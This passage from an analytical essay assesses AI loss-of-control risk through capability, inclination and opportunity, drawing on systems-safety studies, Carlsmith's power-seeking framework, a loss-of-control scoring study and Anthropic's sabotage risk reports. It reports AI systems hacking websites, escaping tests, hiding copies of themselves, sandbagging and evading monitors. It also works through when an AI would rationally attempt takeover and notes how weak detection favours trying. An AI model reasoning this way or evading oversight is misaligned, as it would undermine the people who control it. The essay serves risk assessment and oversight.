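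The last two rows of the table cover access that the agent could obtain. For these, the assessor should list the people who can grant the agent more access and check how often they refuse. A supervisor who has approved 2,000 requests and refused none may be a real check on the agent, but his record is no evidence that he is. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Approving access is a different task, but a busy supervisor who has to investigate before he can refuse is in a similar position.

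An inventory can also show that a system lacks the access it would need to take over. A failure of this agent could do a lot of harm, but nothing in the table would give it lasting power over the hospitals, which could go back to paper schedules while somebody replaced the software. An assessor would not count the agent as able to take over with its present access, but she would need to look again if the company gave it new accounts or replaced the model with a more capable one. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the exercise at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes.

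### What systems-safety studies add

Aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long used the kind of safety analysis that Barrett and colleagues applied to loss of control. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply such methods to a coding agent inside a hypothetical AI company based on public documents. They define loss of control here as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

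One of the methods is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they consider what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was not appropriate, gave it too early or too late, or applied it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for possible causes of these errors. For example, even if no component breaks, a safety team might shut down an agent only after it has done damage, because a warning sat in a queue or the company's procedure for approving a shutdown was slow.

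Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards. Three of them bear directly on opportunity:

- The agent has technical permissions beyond what its task requires.
- It works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene.
- The company has come to depend on it in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

For each kind of access in the inventory, an assessor should compare how quickly the system could do irreversible harm with how quickly somebody would respond. In the hospital example, a faulty version could reach every customer before a reviewer opened the log. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before review of its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has said that its staff often use Claude Mythos Preview for tasks that take hours or a day. If an agent took one action every ten seconds during an eight-hour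 task, and a person reviewed the task half an hour after it ended, the agent would have taken 2,880 actions before the review. This example combines practices from two companies, either of which might block some dangerous actions immediately.

Permissions can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. Carlucci and colleagues use another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how small variations in ordinary work can combine. In one of their patterns, staff grant exceptions one at a time, each for a good reason, while the agent produces more and more code for the same number of reviewers. Together, these changes leave the agent with more access and less supervision. In another, the company upgrades the model overnight, so a more capable system holds the same accounts.

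An assessor could measure several signs of these patterns. Carlucci and colleagues propose tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity. A company with 40 exceptions that nobody has looked at for a year probably knows less about its agent's access than its written policy suggests.

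Carlucci and colleagues also compared AI companies' published safety frameworks with what a complete system of control would need. They found nobody named as responsible for the policy on what a deployed model may access, even though that access can expand over time. The frameworks identify an officer who can approve temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can scale a deployment back. The researchers caution that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without publishing this. If so, an assessor should be able to get a name by asking.

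Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions and did not watch anyone at work, so they present the hazards they identified as possibilities to check. They accept that other analysts might have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. They did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, because that would require data that only the companies have. An assessor can use their work to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how dangerous a particular company's arrangements are.

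### When only a catalyst is missing

Stix and colleagues expect that people will eventually give powerful AI systems so much access that society enters a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a system has enough capability, resources and access to cause loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a catalyst is missing. People could create this state by putting advanced systems in charge of important infrastructure, or an AI system could create it by expanding its own access.

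The catalyst could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended without having the wrong goals. In one harmless example of a malfunction, older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain very rare string of characters.

Stix and colleagues argue that a catalyst will probably come eventually. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove that a complicated system would never malfunction, because people usually discover such failures only when they happen. Every change to a system's model, permissions or setting also creates a new chance of failure. They conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability lead to loss of control, unless people work continuously to prevent it.

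But whether loss of control is likely "eventually" depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant chance of 1 per cent a year would make loss of control more likely than not within a century, but if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total probability never reaches 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues show that it would be hard to reduce the risk to zero, but they don't show that the risk would stay high. Their appeal to precaution is still reasonable when the possible outcomes include extinction.

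A pure malfunction is more likely to cause an accident than a takeover. A random fault in a system that controls a power grid might cause a blackout, but it is unlikely to produce the sustained effort that a takeover needs. A takeover would more likely result from misalignment or from a person deliberately instructing the system to take over.

The state of vulnerability is also hard to use as a test. Its definition requires a system with "sufficient capabilities", so an assessor can't recognise it from a list of what the system can access alone. She has to judge what the system could do with that access, which brings back the disagreements about capability that Stix and colleagues wanted to avoid. They accept that nobody knows when society will cross the threshold.

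### Access that nobody granted

The most obvious objection to judging a system by its access is that a capable system may gain more, by persuading someone to grant it or by breaking in. Stix and colleagues accept that future systems might get around restrictions in ways nobody can currently foresee, and they recommend their framework for the present and near future.

This answer is frank, but it means that the approach works worst for the systems that matter most here. The models that broke into outside organisations in July 2026 reached computers they had no permission to enter. A list of granted access is a fairly complete description of what a weak model can reach, but if the model is a skilled hacker, the assessor also has to test how much further it could get from there. The list is still useful because it shows her which accounts and tools to include in the test.

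### Pressure to grant more

Companies that give their AI systems more access may get more work out of them, and armies may fear falling behind their rivals. Stix and colleagues expect these pressures to weaken the restrictions they recommend, even if people are careful at first. They call it implausible that society will avoid a state of vulnerability, but they still think trying to avoid it is the most robust option today. If that fails, they propose to keep loss of control "suspended" through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans.

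That fallback depends on the same companies and governments continuing to spend money on caution. If competition makes them give up restrictions on access, it may also make them cut back on monitoring. An assessor can't resolve this, but she can record when she made her inventory and whether access has grown since the last one. If an agent has gained ten permissions in six months and lost none, its current permissions are a poor guide to what it will have next year.

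### Access spread over many customers

Suppose that 500 companies use the same model. One lets it schedule hospital appointments, another lets it balance an electricity grid, and a third lets it approve bank transfers. Each company carefully lists what the model controls there and finds that a failure would be serious but containable. If all the copies failed or misbehaved at once, the damage might not be containable, but none of the 500 assessors would have had any reason to consider that possibility.

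The copies share their weights, so a flaw in one may well be a flaw in all of them. Stix and colleagues tell assessors to look for failures that could spread between connected systems, but they designed their checklist for one deployment at a time, and these companies' systems may have no connection apart from the model. The state of vulnerability they describe is a condition of society as a whole, so assessors can't establish it by completing the checklist separately for each of 500 deployments.

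The model's developer is best placed to add up the access, since it knows who its customers are. But it may not know which accounts they have connected to the model, and if it has published the weights, it may not know who is using them. A regulator could collect the inventories, but it would first have to require companies to make them in a common format. Until someone adds up the access, an assessor can say with some confidence what one customer's system can reach, but not what the model can reach in total.

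### The cost of refusing access

People lose the benefits of any access they take away from a system. In the email example, Stix and colleagues suggest limiting the assistant's memory to the current conversation so that it can't leak other messages, and accept that this would make it less helpful. They say such restrictions may not always be desirable for society, and that deployers should weigh the risks against the benefits.

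Stix and colleagues also recommend giving a system only the access that its task strictly requires, but what it requires depends on how the task is described. If the hospital software agent's job is to fix bugs, it doesn't need access to the release system. If its job is to keep the software running day and night, it might, because a fault could disrupt emergency care while the company's engineers are asleep. The company could justify almost any permission by making the job description broad enough. Stix and colleagues leave the question of which access is strictly necessary in high-stakes settings to future research. In the meantime, an assessor should examine the job description as critically as the permissions, and find out what the hospitals would lose if the agent had a smaller job.

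## Combining the three factors into an estimate of risk

An assessor who has studied a system's capability, inclination and opportunity still has to estimate how dangerous the system is. The obvious method, giving each factor a number and multiplying them as Singer did with capability and intent, works badly because the factors depend on one another.

Suppose one in ten future AI systems will be inclined to seize control and one in ten will be able to. One in a hundred will have both traits if the two are unrelated, but as many as one in ten could if the same training produces both. Training models to finish long projects may well have this effect, since it makes them more capable and teaches them to plan and persist, which a bid for power requires. Opportunity may also rise with capability, because companies tend to give their best models the most access.

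Capability and opportunity also affect intent more directly. A bank employee who would never try to guess the code to the vault might be tempted if she found the door open. Similarly, an AI that weighs its options will be more inclined to attempt a takeover if it is likely to succeed, which depends on its capability and opportunity.

### What an AI would weigh before trying

Carlsmith starts from an AI that already plans and cares about outcomes far enough ahead, and asks when it would be rational for it to go rogue. He compares its best plan for gaining power with the best thing it could do instead. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where the plan is to take over the world, the comparison depends on five things:

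- **Satisfaction (S)** is how much the AI values its best option that does not involve a takeover.
- **Ambition (A)** is how much it values the world it would have after a successful takeover, leaving aside what it did to get there.
- **Inhibition (I)** is how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way to success, such as lying or killing.
- **Chance of success (p)** is the AI's own estimate of how likely its best takeover plan is to work.
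- **Aversion to failure** is how much it dislikes trying and failing. Below, F stands for the value it puts on that outcome, so a strong aversion means a low or negative F.

An AI's ambition to take over depends on which kinds of takeover are available to it. A person might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one he could get only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needs help from other AI systems with different values would also have to share what it won, which could make takeover less attractive.

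Carlsmith assumes that the AI reasons roughly in terms of expected value, but he presents his account as a diagram and gives no formula. One can turn it into a simple rule, though the rule and the numbers that follow are not his:

> Attempt a takeover if p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S

The left side is the average value of trying. With probability p the AI gets the world it wants, minus whatever it disliked doing on the way, and otherwise it gets the outcome of a failed attempt. The right side is the value of not trying. Provided that success is worth more to the AI than failure, it should try once p rises above a tipping point:

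> p > (S − F) / (A − I − F)

Suppose A is 1, S is 0.6, I is 0.1 and F is 0. The tipping point is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The table shows how it moves when one of these values changes.

| Change | S | I | F | Tipping point for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Failure is worse for the AI | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.79 |
| The AI is happier with its best alternative | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 |
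| The AI gets almost nothing it wants otherwise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| The AI has much stronger inhibitions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | none: it never tries |

### How access can change the choice

Suppose the AI in the first row thinks that a takeover attempt would have a 50 per cent chance of success. Trying is worth 0.45 to it, which is less than 0.6, so it doesn't try. Then an administrator gives it a cloud account where it could hide copies of itself, and its estimate rises to 70 per cent. Trying is now worth 0.63, so it tries. Nobody retrained it, and its values have not changed. An evaluator who watched it before it got the account would have seen a well-behaved system and might have recorded a low inclination.

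More access can raise both the chance that an AI tries to take over and the chance that it succeeds, so risk can grow faster than access. Suppose an AI tries only if its chance of success, p, is above some tipping point, and an assessor who has no idea where that point lies treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the AI judges its chances accurately, the probability that it tries is p, and the probability that it tries and succeeds is p². Doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 quadruples the risk, from 9 per cent to 36 per cent.

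An AI would decide whether to try based on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An overconfident AI would tend to try too early and fail, which might do a lot of damage but would also warn people. Carlsmith assumes that the AI is at least fairly well calibrated, so an assessor who expects such a warning needs a reason to think the AI would be overconfident.

Monitoring can deter a takeover attempt even if it does nothing to prevent one from succeeding. If a failed attempt went unnoticed, the AI could go back to its ordinary work, about as well off as if it had not tried. Setting F equal to S reduces the rule to A − I > S, which does not depend on p. An AI that would prefer a successful takeover to its present situation should then try however small its chance, because it loses almost nothing if it fails. Reliable detection, followed by a response that the AI wants to avoid, gives it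 a reason to wait for better odds.

The last row of the table is the most reassuring case. When A − I is no greater than S, and failure is no better for the AI than leaving things alone, no amount of access makes takeover worth attempting. An assessor who could establish that both conditions hold could ignore p unless the AI's values changed. But to establish this, she would have to know how the AI values a situation it has probably never been in.

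Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to influence an AI's choice. "Motivation control" shapes what the AI wants, for example by strengthening its inhibitions, and "option control" shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried. He thinks writers on AI safety focus too much on two extremes, an AI that people could trust with any amount of power and an AI that they could contain whatever it wanted. Societies deal with crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to be useful for AI, especially systems that are not yet vastly better than humans.

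### What happens when takeover is easy

The classic argument that a superintelligent AI would seize power assumes that it could do so very easily and in many ways. This makes most of the terms in the rule irrelevant. If p is close to 1, the AI hardly needs to consider failure. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out, such as deceiving people in a way that it doesn't count as lying. Even a slight preference for the world after a takeover is then enough for the AI to attempt one.

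Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip shows how much depends on this assumption. The AI makes its paperclip, then takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99 per cent sure that it does. If a successful takeover would make the AI certain, and a failed one would lead people to shut it down and destroy the paperclip, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* therefore treats a 1 per cent risk of failure as enough to make this plan look unattractive.

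Readers of that essay raised objections from both sides. One expected an AI to get almost no satisfaction from any harmless alternative, because its values would hardly overlap with human ones. That roughly matches the fourth row of the table, where the AI attempts a takeover at odds of about one in nine. The reader also worried that if people made harmless behaviour the AI's best option, it would choose plans that looked harmless while slowly improving its position.

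Another reader thought that lawful alternatives would usually be better for the AI, which would make S high. The AI could sell its labour, get rich and buy a huge number of paperclips without the losses and danger of a war in which other AI systems might fight against it. Others in the discussion replied that an AI might take control without a war, through persuasion or legal lobbying. The "harmless" option could then itself end in takeover, and comparing S with the value of an open attempt would miss that risk.

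Nobody can currently measure these values, so an assessor cannot use the rule to calculate a probability for a real system, but she can use it to identify changes that should prompt a new assessment. New access, weaker monitoring and an announcement that the company will soon retire the model could each move a system past its tipping point.

### Carlsmith's estimate of 2021

Carlsmith's best-known numerical estimate is in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones were true.

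| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that is highly capable, plans, and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
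| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Each probability takes the earlier premises into account, so multiplying them does not assume that the premises are independent. Estimating such probabilities well is hard. Someone who assumes that misaligned systems have already done $1 trillion of damage should expect those systems to be unusually capable, or the defenders unusually weak, and should raise the next probability. Forgetting to do this tends to make the result too low. Long chains are also sensitive to small changes. Raising each of six probabilities from 80 to 90 per cent raises the result from 26 to 53 per cent.

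The estimate covered a whole civilisation over half a century, so it doesn't help in judging a particular model. It also did little to explain when an AI would find seeking power worthwhile. Carlsmith has since written that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work, and his account of incentives is partly an attempt to correct that.

### A score for each model

Huang and colleagues applied multiplication to individual models. They divided their three factors into 13 aspects and measured these with 29 tasks:

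- Misaligned motive (M) covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- Harm-enabling capability (C) covers autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion (E) covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

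Each task gives a score from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiply:

> LoC = M × C × E

They calculated this loss-of-control score for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They then ran the models in isolated environments through 400 test cases (20 scenarios with 20 variations each). They counted a case as a failure only if the model carried out the harmful behaviour and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

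The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is a strong result for a set of fairly cheap tests, but it comes from only 13 models. Treating the models as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, but they are not fully independent because five belong to the Qwen family. When Huang and colleagues tried to predict failures for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting in which scenarios a given model will fail.

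Some of the correlation may come from how the study defines failure. To count as a failure, a model has to be capable enough to finish the harmful task and evasive enough to get past the monitor, and the score already includes measures of both. Huang and colleagues also don't report whether adding the factors would have predicted failures just as well, so the result supports their choice of factors more than their choice to multiply them. They acknowledge that the formula doesn't settle how the factors interact in detail, and that they tested it only on simulations.

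The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. They combine such different things as accuracy on chemistry questions and how often a model prefers text written by AI, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17 per cent chance of losing control. Some components are also doubtful signs of danger. In one of the two tests of curiosity, a model raises its motive score by asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question, which most people would consider good behaviour.

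### Whether the scenarios supplied the motive

Some of the models that Huang and colleagues describe as autonomously pursuing misaligned goals appear to have been following instructions, judging by the prompts they print. In one scenario, a model has to analyse malicious software and then destroy it, but decides to keep a secret copy. The researchers attribute this to "intense curiosity" that overrides its instructions. Yet the system prompt, which sets out the model's role, appears to order it to hide a copy before deleting the original, and the model's written reasoning includes this among the things it needs to do.

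Other prompts apply strong pressure but give less direct orders. One assigns the model a grand role in shaping superintelligence, then asks it to prepare another model for training. Another describes an emergency and asks the model to use a second agent to reach a database it can't access itself.

A high failure rate matters because a malicious user could misuse a model that goes along with such prompts, but it is weak evidence that the model would do the same unprompted. *SysAdmin* showed that a model may seek power only occasionally under ordinary instructions but every time when told to. The failure rates of Huang and colleagues probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of measurement, and where they fall may vary by scenario.

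The score has no term for access, and every model in a given scenario worked in the same environment, so the study could not have shown how much access matters. If a company gave one of these models control of a power grid, the model's score would stay the same.

The framework seems most useful for deciding what to fix. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B scored badly on self-preservation, bias towards AI and sycophancy. After further training on those three aspects, its average failure rate fell from 32 to 25 per cent, with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at reduced the rate from 32 to 30 per cent without retraining. Using both measures brought it to 22 per cent. If each had cut failures by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate would have been about 23 per cent, so multiplying the separate effects predicted the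 combined result quite well, although this is one model and the changes were small.

### Equal products, unequal dangers

Consider two systems, scored from 0 to 1 on capability, inclination and opportunity:

> System X: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
>
> System Y: 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.081

X is very capable and strongly inclined to seize control, but it has almost no access. Y is moderate on all three factors. If someone raises each system's access to 0.9, X's risk score rises to 0.73 and Y's to only 0.18. An administrator could make X extremely dangerous in an afternoon just by granting it that access.

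Huang and colleagues note that systems with the same total can have very different combinations of factors, as Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 do, and that a change in a single factor can make a system dangerous. An assessor should therefore report the three numbers along with the product, and say how quickly each could change and who could change it. If X's low score were for inclination instead, the company would have to worry about who could retrain or instruct the model, and whether its tests had been good enough to justify the score.

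### How Anthropic estimates the risk from its own models

Anthropic rates risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

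These ratings concern a model that uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. They do not estimate the chance that a model takes over. Anthropic's example of a very large effect is an increase of at least half in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A model that cannot seize control itself could therefore still count as a serious risk, because it might help a more powerful successor to do so.

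In the April update, Anthropic assumes that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds despite the company's precautions. Anthropic assesses these two conditions separately, then applies the results to six pathways. A model might deliberately do poor work across safety research, undermine particular projects, plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the data that future models learn from, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without authorisation.

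Limits on opportunity do little to reduce the estimate. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six pathways. Anthropic states that it cannot rely on limited access alone to rule out any of the pathways. The estimate therefore depends on what the model would attempt and whether the company would catch it.

### The August model

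The August report adds two pathways: undermining research at other AI developers and influencing decisions in major governments. It also has a more elaborate calculation, which Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through claim by claim. Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm one should expect from misaligned computations after allowing for whatever people manage to prevent. For misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of the eight pathways, it adds up three kinds, and each kind is a product:

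> probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The main claims are these.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would people prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | expected harm is low | likely |
| Unknown, severe and present across many situations | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | expected harm is low, with less confidence | likely |

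Adding several products is better than using only one because it shows which assumption protects people from which problem. For example, Anthropic would be only somewhat confident of stopping a model that was misaligned across the board, so its low risk estimate depends mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Zvi accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure the terms.

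A larger difficulty is that the terms share an assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan or act against the company without leaving evidence. This supports its claims that severe misalignment is rare, since the company would expect to have seen signs of it, and that monitoring would stop an attempt. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

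Multiplying the average probabilities of the factors can understate the risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a model cannot hide its actions. If it cannot, there is a 1 per cent chance that it attempts serious harm and a 5 per cent chance that precautions fail. If it can, those chances rise to 20 per cent and 80 per cent. Averaged over both cases, the chance of an attempt is about 2 per cent and the chance that precautions fail is about 9 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of 0.17 per cent. The correct method is to calculate the risk in each case, weight it by the probability of that case, and add the results. This gives 0.85 per cent, about five times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case in which the model can hide its actions.

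Zvi thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he is sceptical of the evidence, which comes largely from evaluations that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise as tests. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice trouble. By his account, the company ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. It found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

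The calculation of incentives also makes the distinction between misalignment "across many situations" and misalignment "limited to certain situations" less reassuring. Zvi points out that a model could misbehave only when it is sure that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. An AI with a tipping point of 0.67 would fit this description, because it would behave well except where it expected to win. In April Anthropic wrote that a model might misbehave in the same situations that offer a good opportunity for harm, but that it expected this to be rare. That is reasonable if the misbehaviour is unrelated to the opportunity, but a model that weighs its chances will tend to misbehave when the opportunity is good.

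### Rare attempts over many runs

Anthropic could call Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and its riskiest because alignment affects how often a model tries to do harm in a given run, while total risk also depends on the number of runs and how often attempts succeed. The April update describes Mythos Preview as much more capable than any earlier model, better at working around restrictions, and used more autonomously.

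Suppose a hypothetical older model attempts something seriously harmful once in 10,000 runs, and one in 1,000 attempts succeeds. Over 100,000 runs a year, we would expect ten attempts and 0.01 successes. A newer model makes an attempt only once in 100,000 runs, but one in 100 attempts succeeds and the company runs it ten million times a year, so we would expect 100 attempts and one success. The newer model is a tenth as likely to attempt harm in any given run, but its expected number of successes over the year is 100 times higher.

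Even if a model is very unlikely to attempt a takeover in any one run, it can be likely to attempt one over many runs. If the chance is one in 100,000 per run, the chance of at least one attempt in 100,000 independent runs is about 63 per cent.

Rates of this order are plausible. Three hacking incidents in 141,006 cases of unintended internet access is a rate of about one in 47,000. But the incidents happened during security tests, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do the same in ordinary office work.

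Real runs are not independent, however. A flaw that needs an unusual trigger might produce no attempts for months and then thousands in a day, when many users happen to supply it. The average rate would be too high for the quiet months and too low for that day.

Repeated attempts also give people more chances to notice. Anthropic relies on this in its August report, arguing that a model would probably need several attempts to succeed and that the company would catch at least one. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding undetected and a 50 per cent chance of being detected, and that the company withdraws the model after the first detection. The chance that the model ever succeeds is then 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2 per cent, even with no limit on the number of attempts. If the chance of detection falls to 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of success rises to 50 per cent.

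The argument works only if detection leads to action. Zvi objects that a dangerous attempt might look much like the misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate, such as a model getting around a restriction to finish its task. Staff who have seen 500 harmless cases may not notice that the next one is dangerous. An assessor should therefore find out what the company did after its most recent alerts, as well as how many it received.

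### Watching for warnings

In a 2026 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly approach loss of control as a problem of "indications and warning", a method intelligence services use to anticipate attacks. Analysts work out what an enemy would have to do before attacking, list the signs that people could observe, and watch for them. One such sign is an army moving large supplies of blood to the border, which it has little reason to do if it is only exercising.

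For an AI system, a list of this kind might include attempts by the model to obtain credentials it doesn't need, a sudden gap between its test scores and its performance at work, or a growing number of permission exceptions. An assessor can act on these signs without estimating the probability of takeover. She can decide in advance that the company will withdraw the model's access if a certain combination appears, which avoids an argument about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 3 per cent.

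Relying on indicators still requires a rough judgement of probability, because someone has to decide how many signs justify an alarm. Models have already shown many of the signs, such as deceiving people and breaking out of test environments, so an alarm triggered by single incidents would go off constantly. An AI that was waiting for its chances of success to improve might also show very few signs before it acted. For such a system, the most useful indicators are changes that people make, such as giving it new access or reducing monitoring, because the AI cannot hide them by behaving well.

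The two methods work better together because a calculation shows which factor is keeping the risk low, and an assessor can then choose indicators that would reveal a change in that factor. For System X, which has high capability and inclination but almost no access, she should ask for an alert whenever anyone grants a new permission. For a model that already has wide access and is trusted because of its good record, that alert would come too late, and she would do better to watch for evidence that the model can hide what it does.

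## What follows from defining the class by one factor

A regulator or company board usually wants a yes or no answer about whether a system could take over. The quickest way to get one is to judge by only one of the three factors. The choice of factor decides which systems people watch, and it affects how large they think the risk is and what they do about it.

### Four systems

Suppose a government agency has to judge four AI systems.

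- **System A is capable only.** A university runs it on a machine with no network connection, and it has shown no tendency to seek power.
- **System B is inclined and has access.** It is an old, weak model that administers accounts at a national payments company. It gives itself rights it doesn't need, and when staff remove them it looks for another way to get them back.
- **System C is capable and inclined.** It tried to escape during a test, so its developer keeps it on a sealed server for study.
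- **System D is capable and has access.** It helps to run a country's electricity grid and has behaved well for a year.

The agency could never be this sure about real systems, but assume for now that the descriptions are correct.

| Definition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | in | out | in | in |
| Inclination | out | in | in | out |
| Opportunity | out | in | out | in |
| All three | out | out | out | out |

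The agency would get a different list from each definition. If the agency required both capability and inclination, as *SysAdmin* does for loss of control, it would list only C, which is already locked away. If it required all three factors, it would list nothing, even though B, C and D each lack only one.

### How fast the missing factor can arrive

C lacks access, but someone could give it access in a day, for example by connecting the sealed server to the internet to install an update. C is also the only one of the four with both a reason to look for access and the skill to find it, so it might escape without anyone deciding to release it.

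D lacks inclination, which a prompt can supply in seconds, as one did in *SysAdmin*. Retraining takes longer, but it can change a model's inclination by accident. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test of 200 multiple-choice questions about failures such as deception and power-seeking. Researchers asked a model each question 20 times, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Some models' answers shifted after any fine-tuning, even on purely factual material, so the researchers had to measure this shift separately before they could attribute a change to a particular dataset.

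*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen 3.6-27B to make false claims and never admit that they were false. All the copies made the claims, but those that still internally favoured the truth tended to give more misaligned answers. If the electricity company trained D to repeat a false official line about power cuts, the training might also change D in other ways. Neither study shows that fine-tuning makes a model try to seize control, but both give the agency a reason to test D again after every round of training.

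B lacks capability, which a better model could provide. B's owner can install one in an evening if it is already on the market, but may have to wait months if nobody has built it yet. The new model would have different weights, so B's inclination might disappear with the old ones. The inclination would be more likely to survive if it came from B's instructions or stored notes, which the new model would inherit. Giving B better tools is riskier in this respect, because they can make B more capable without replacing the model that has the inclination.

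A lacks two factors, but one decision could supply both. If a company turned A into an agent, it would give A accounts to work with and goals to pursue, and those goals could lead A to seek power. A may therefore be no further from being dangerous than the other three.

### The same danger in four different figures

An estimate of "the risk from such systems" depends on which systems it includes. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 have wide access, 100 are capable of taking over if they also have access, and 50 are inclined to try. Five are both capable and inclined, and two of those five also have access. Each of these two has a 10 per cent chance of taking over this year, and the other 998 have no chance.

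| Definition | Systems in the class | Average chance that a member takes over | Remedy the definition suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 200 | 0.1% | restrict access |
| Capability | 100 | 0.2% | do not build them |
| Inclination | 50 | 0.4% | align them |
| All three | 2 | 10% | stop them at once |

The average varies by a factor of 100, but the danger to the country is the same in every row. If the two dangerous systems act independently, the chance that at least one takes over is 19 per cent. A company that wanted to reassure people could truthfully say that a system capable of takeover has only a 0.2 per cent chance of carrying one out, and a campaigner could truthfully reply that the chance is 10 per cent for systems with the capability, intent and opportunity. People can compare such claims only if they know how many systems each speaker is counting.

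### Which mistakes each definition leads to

A definition can cause a false alarm by including a system that would never take over, or a miss by leaving out one that would.

If people define the class by capability, most of the systems in it are false alarms. In the invented country, 95 of the 100 have no inclination to take over. This definition rarely misses a dangerous system, because a system that cannot succeed is not yet a threat, but people need to reassess B whenever its owner upgrades it. A new prompt or password doesn't change the classification, so A, C and D would be on the list before anything went wrong. The natural remedy is to not build such systems, as Cohen and colleagues propose for long-term planning agents. The main drawback is losing whatever the harmless ones could have done.

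On the view of domination that Bales takes from Pettit, not all of these are false alarms. D is a problem however well it behaves, because it already runs the grid. A doesn't raise the same problem, because it controls nothing.

Defining the class by inclination leads to both kinds of error. B is a false alarm for now because it is too weak to succeed. The list omits D, although one instruction could put it there. It also omits any system that hides its inclination, and a real agency, unlike the one in this example, would not know how many such systems existed. The remedy is alignment, which deals with the cause of the danger and lets people keep using the system. But developers would have to know that they had changed the system's inclination, not just its behavior in tests.

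An agency that judges by opportunity can check its list more easily than the other agencies can check theirs, but the list will be long and full of weak systems. It will also leave out C. Restricting access is quick and works well on B, which probably can't get around the restriction, but it works less well on a system that is skilled at hacking.

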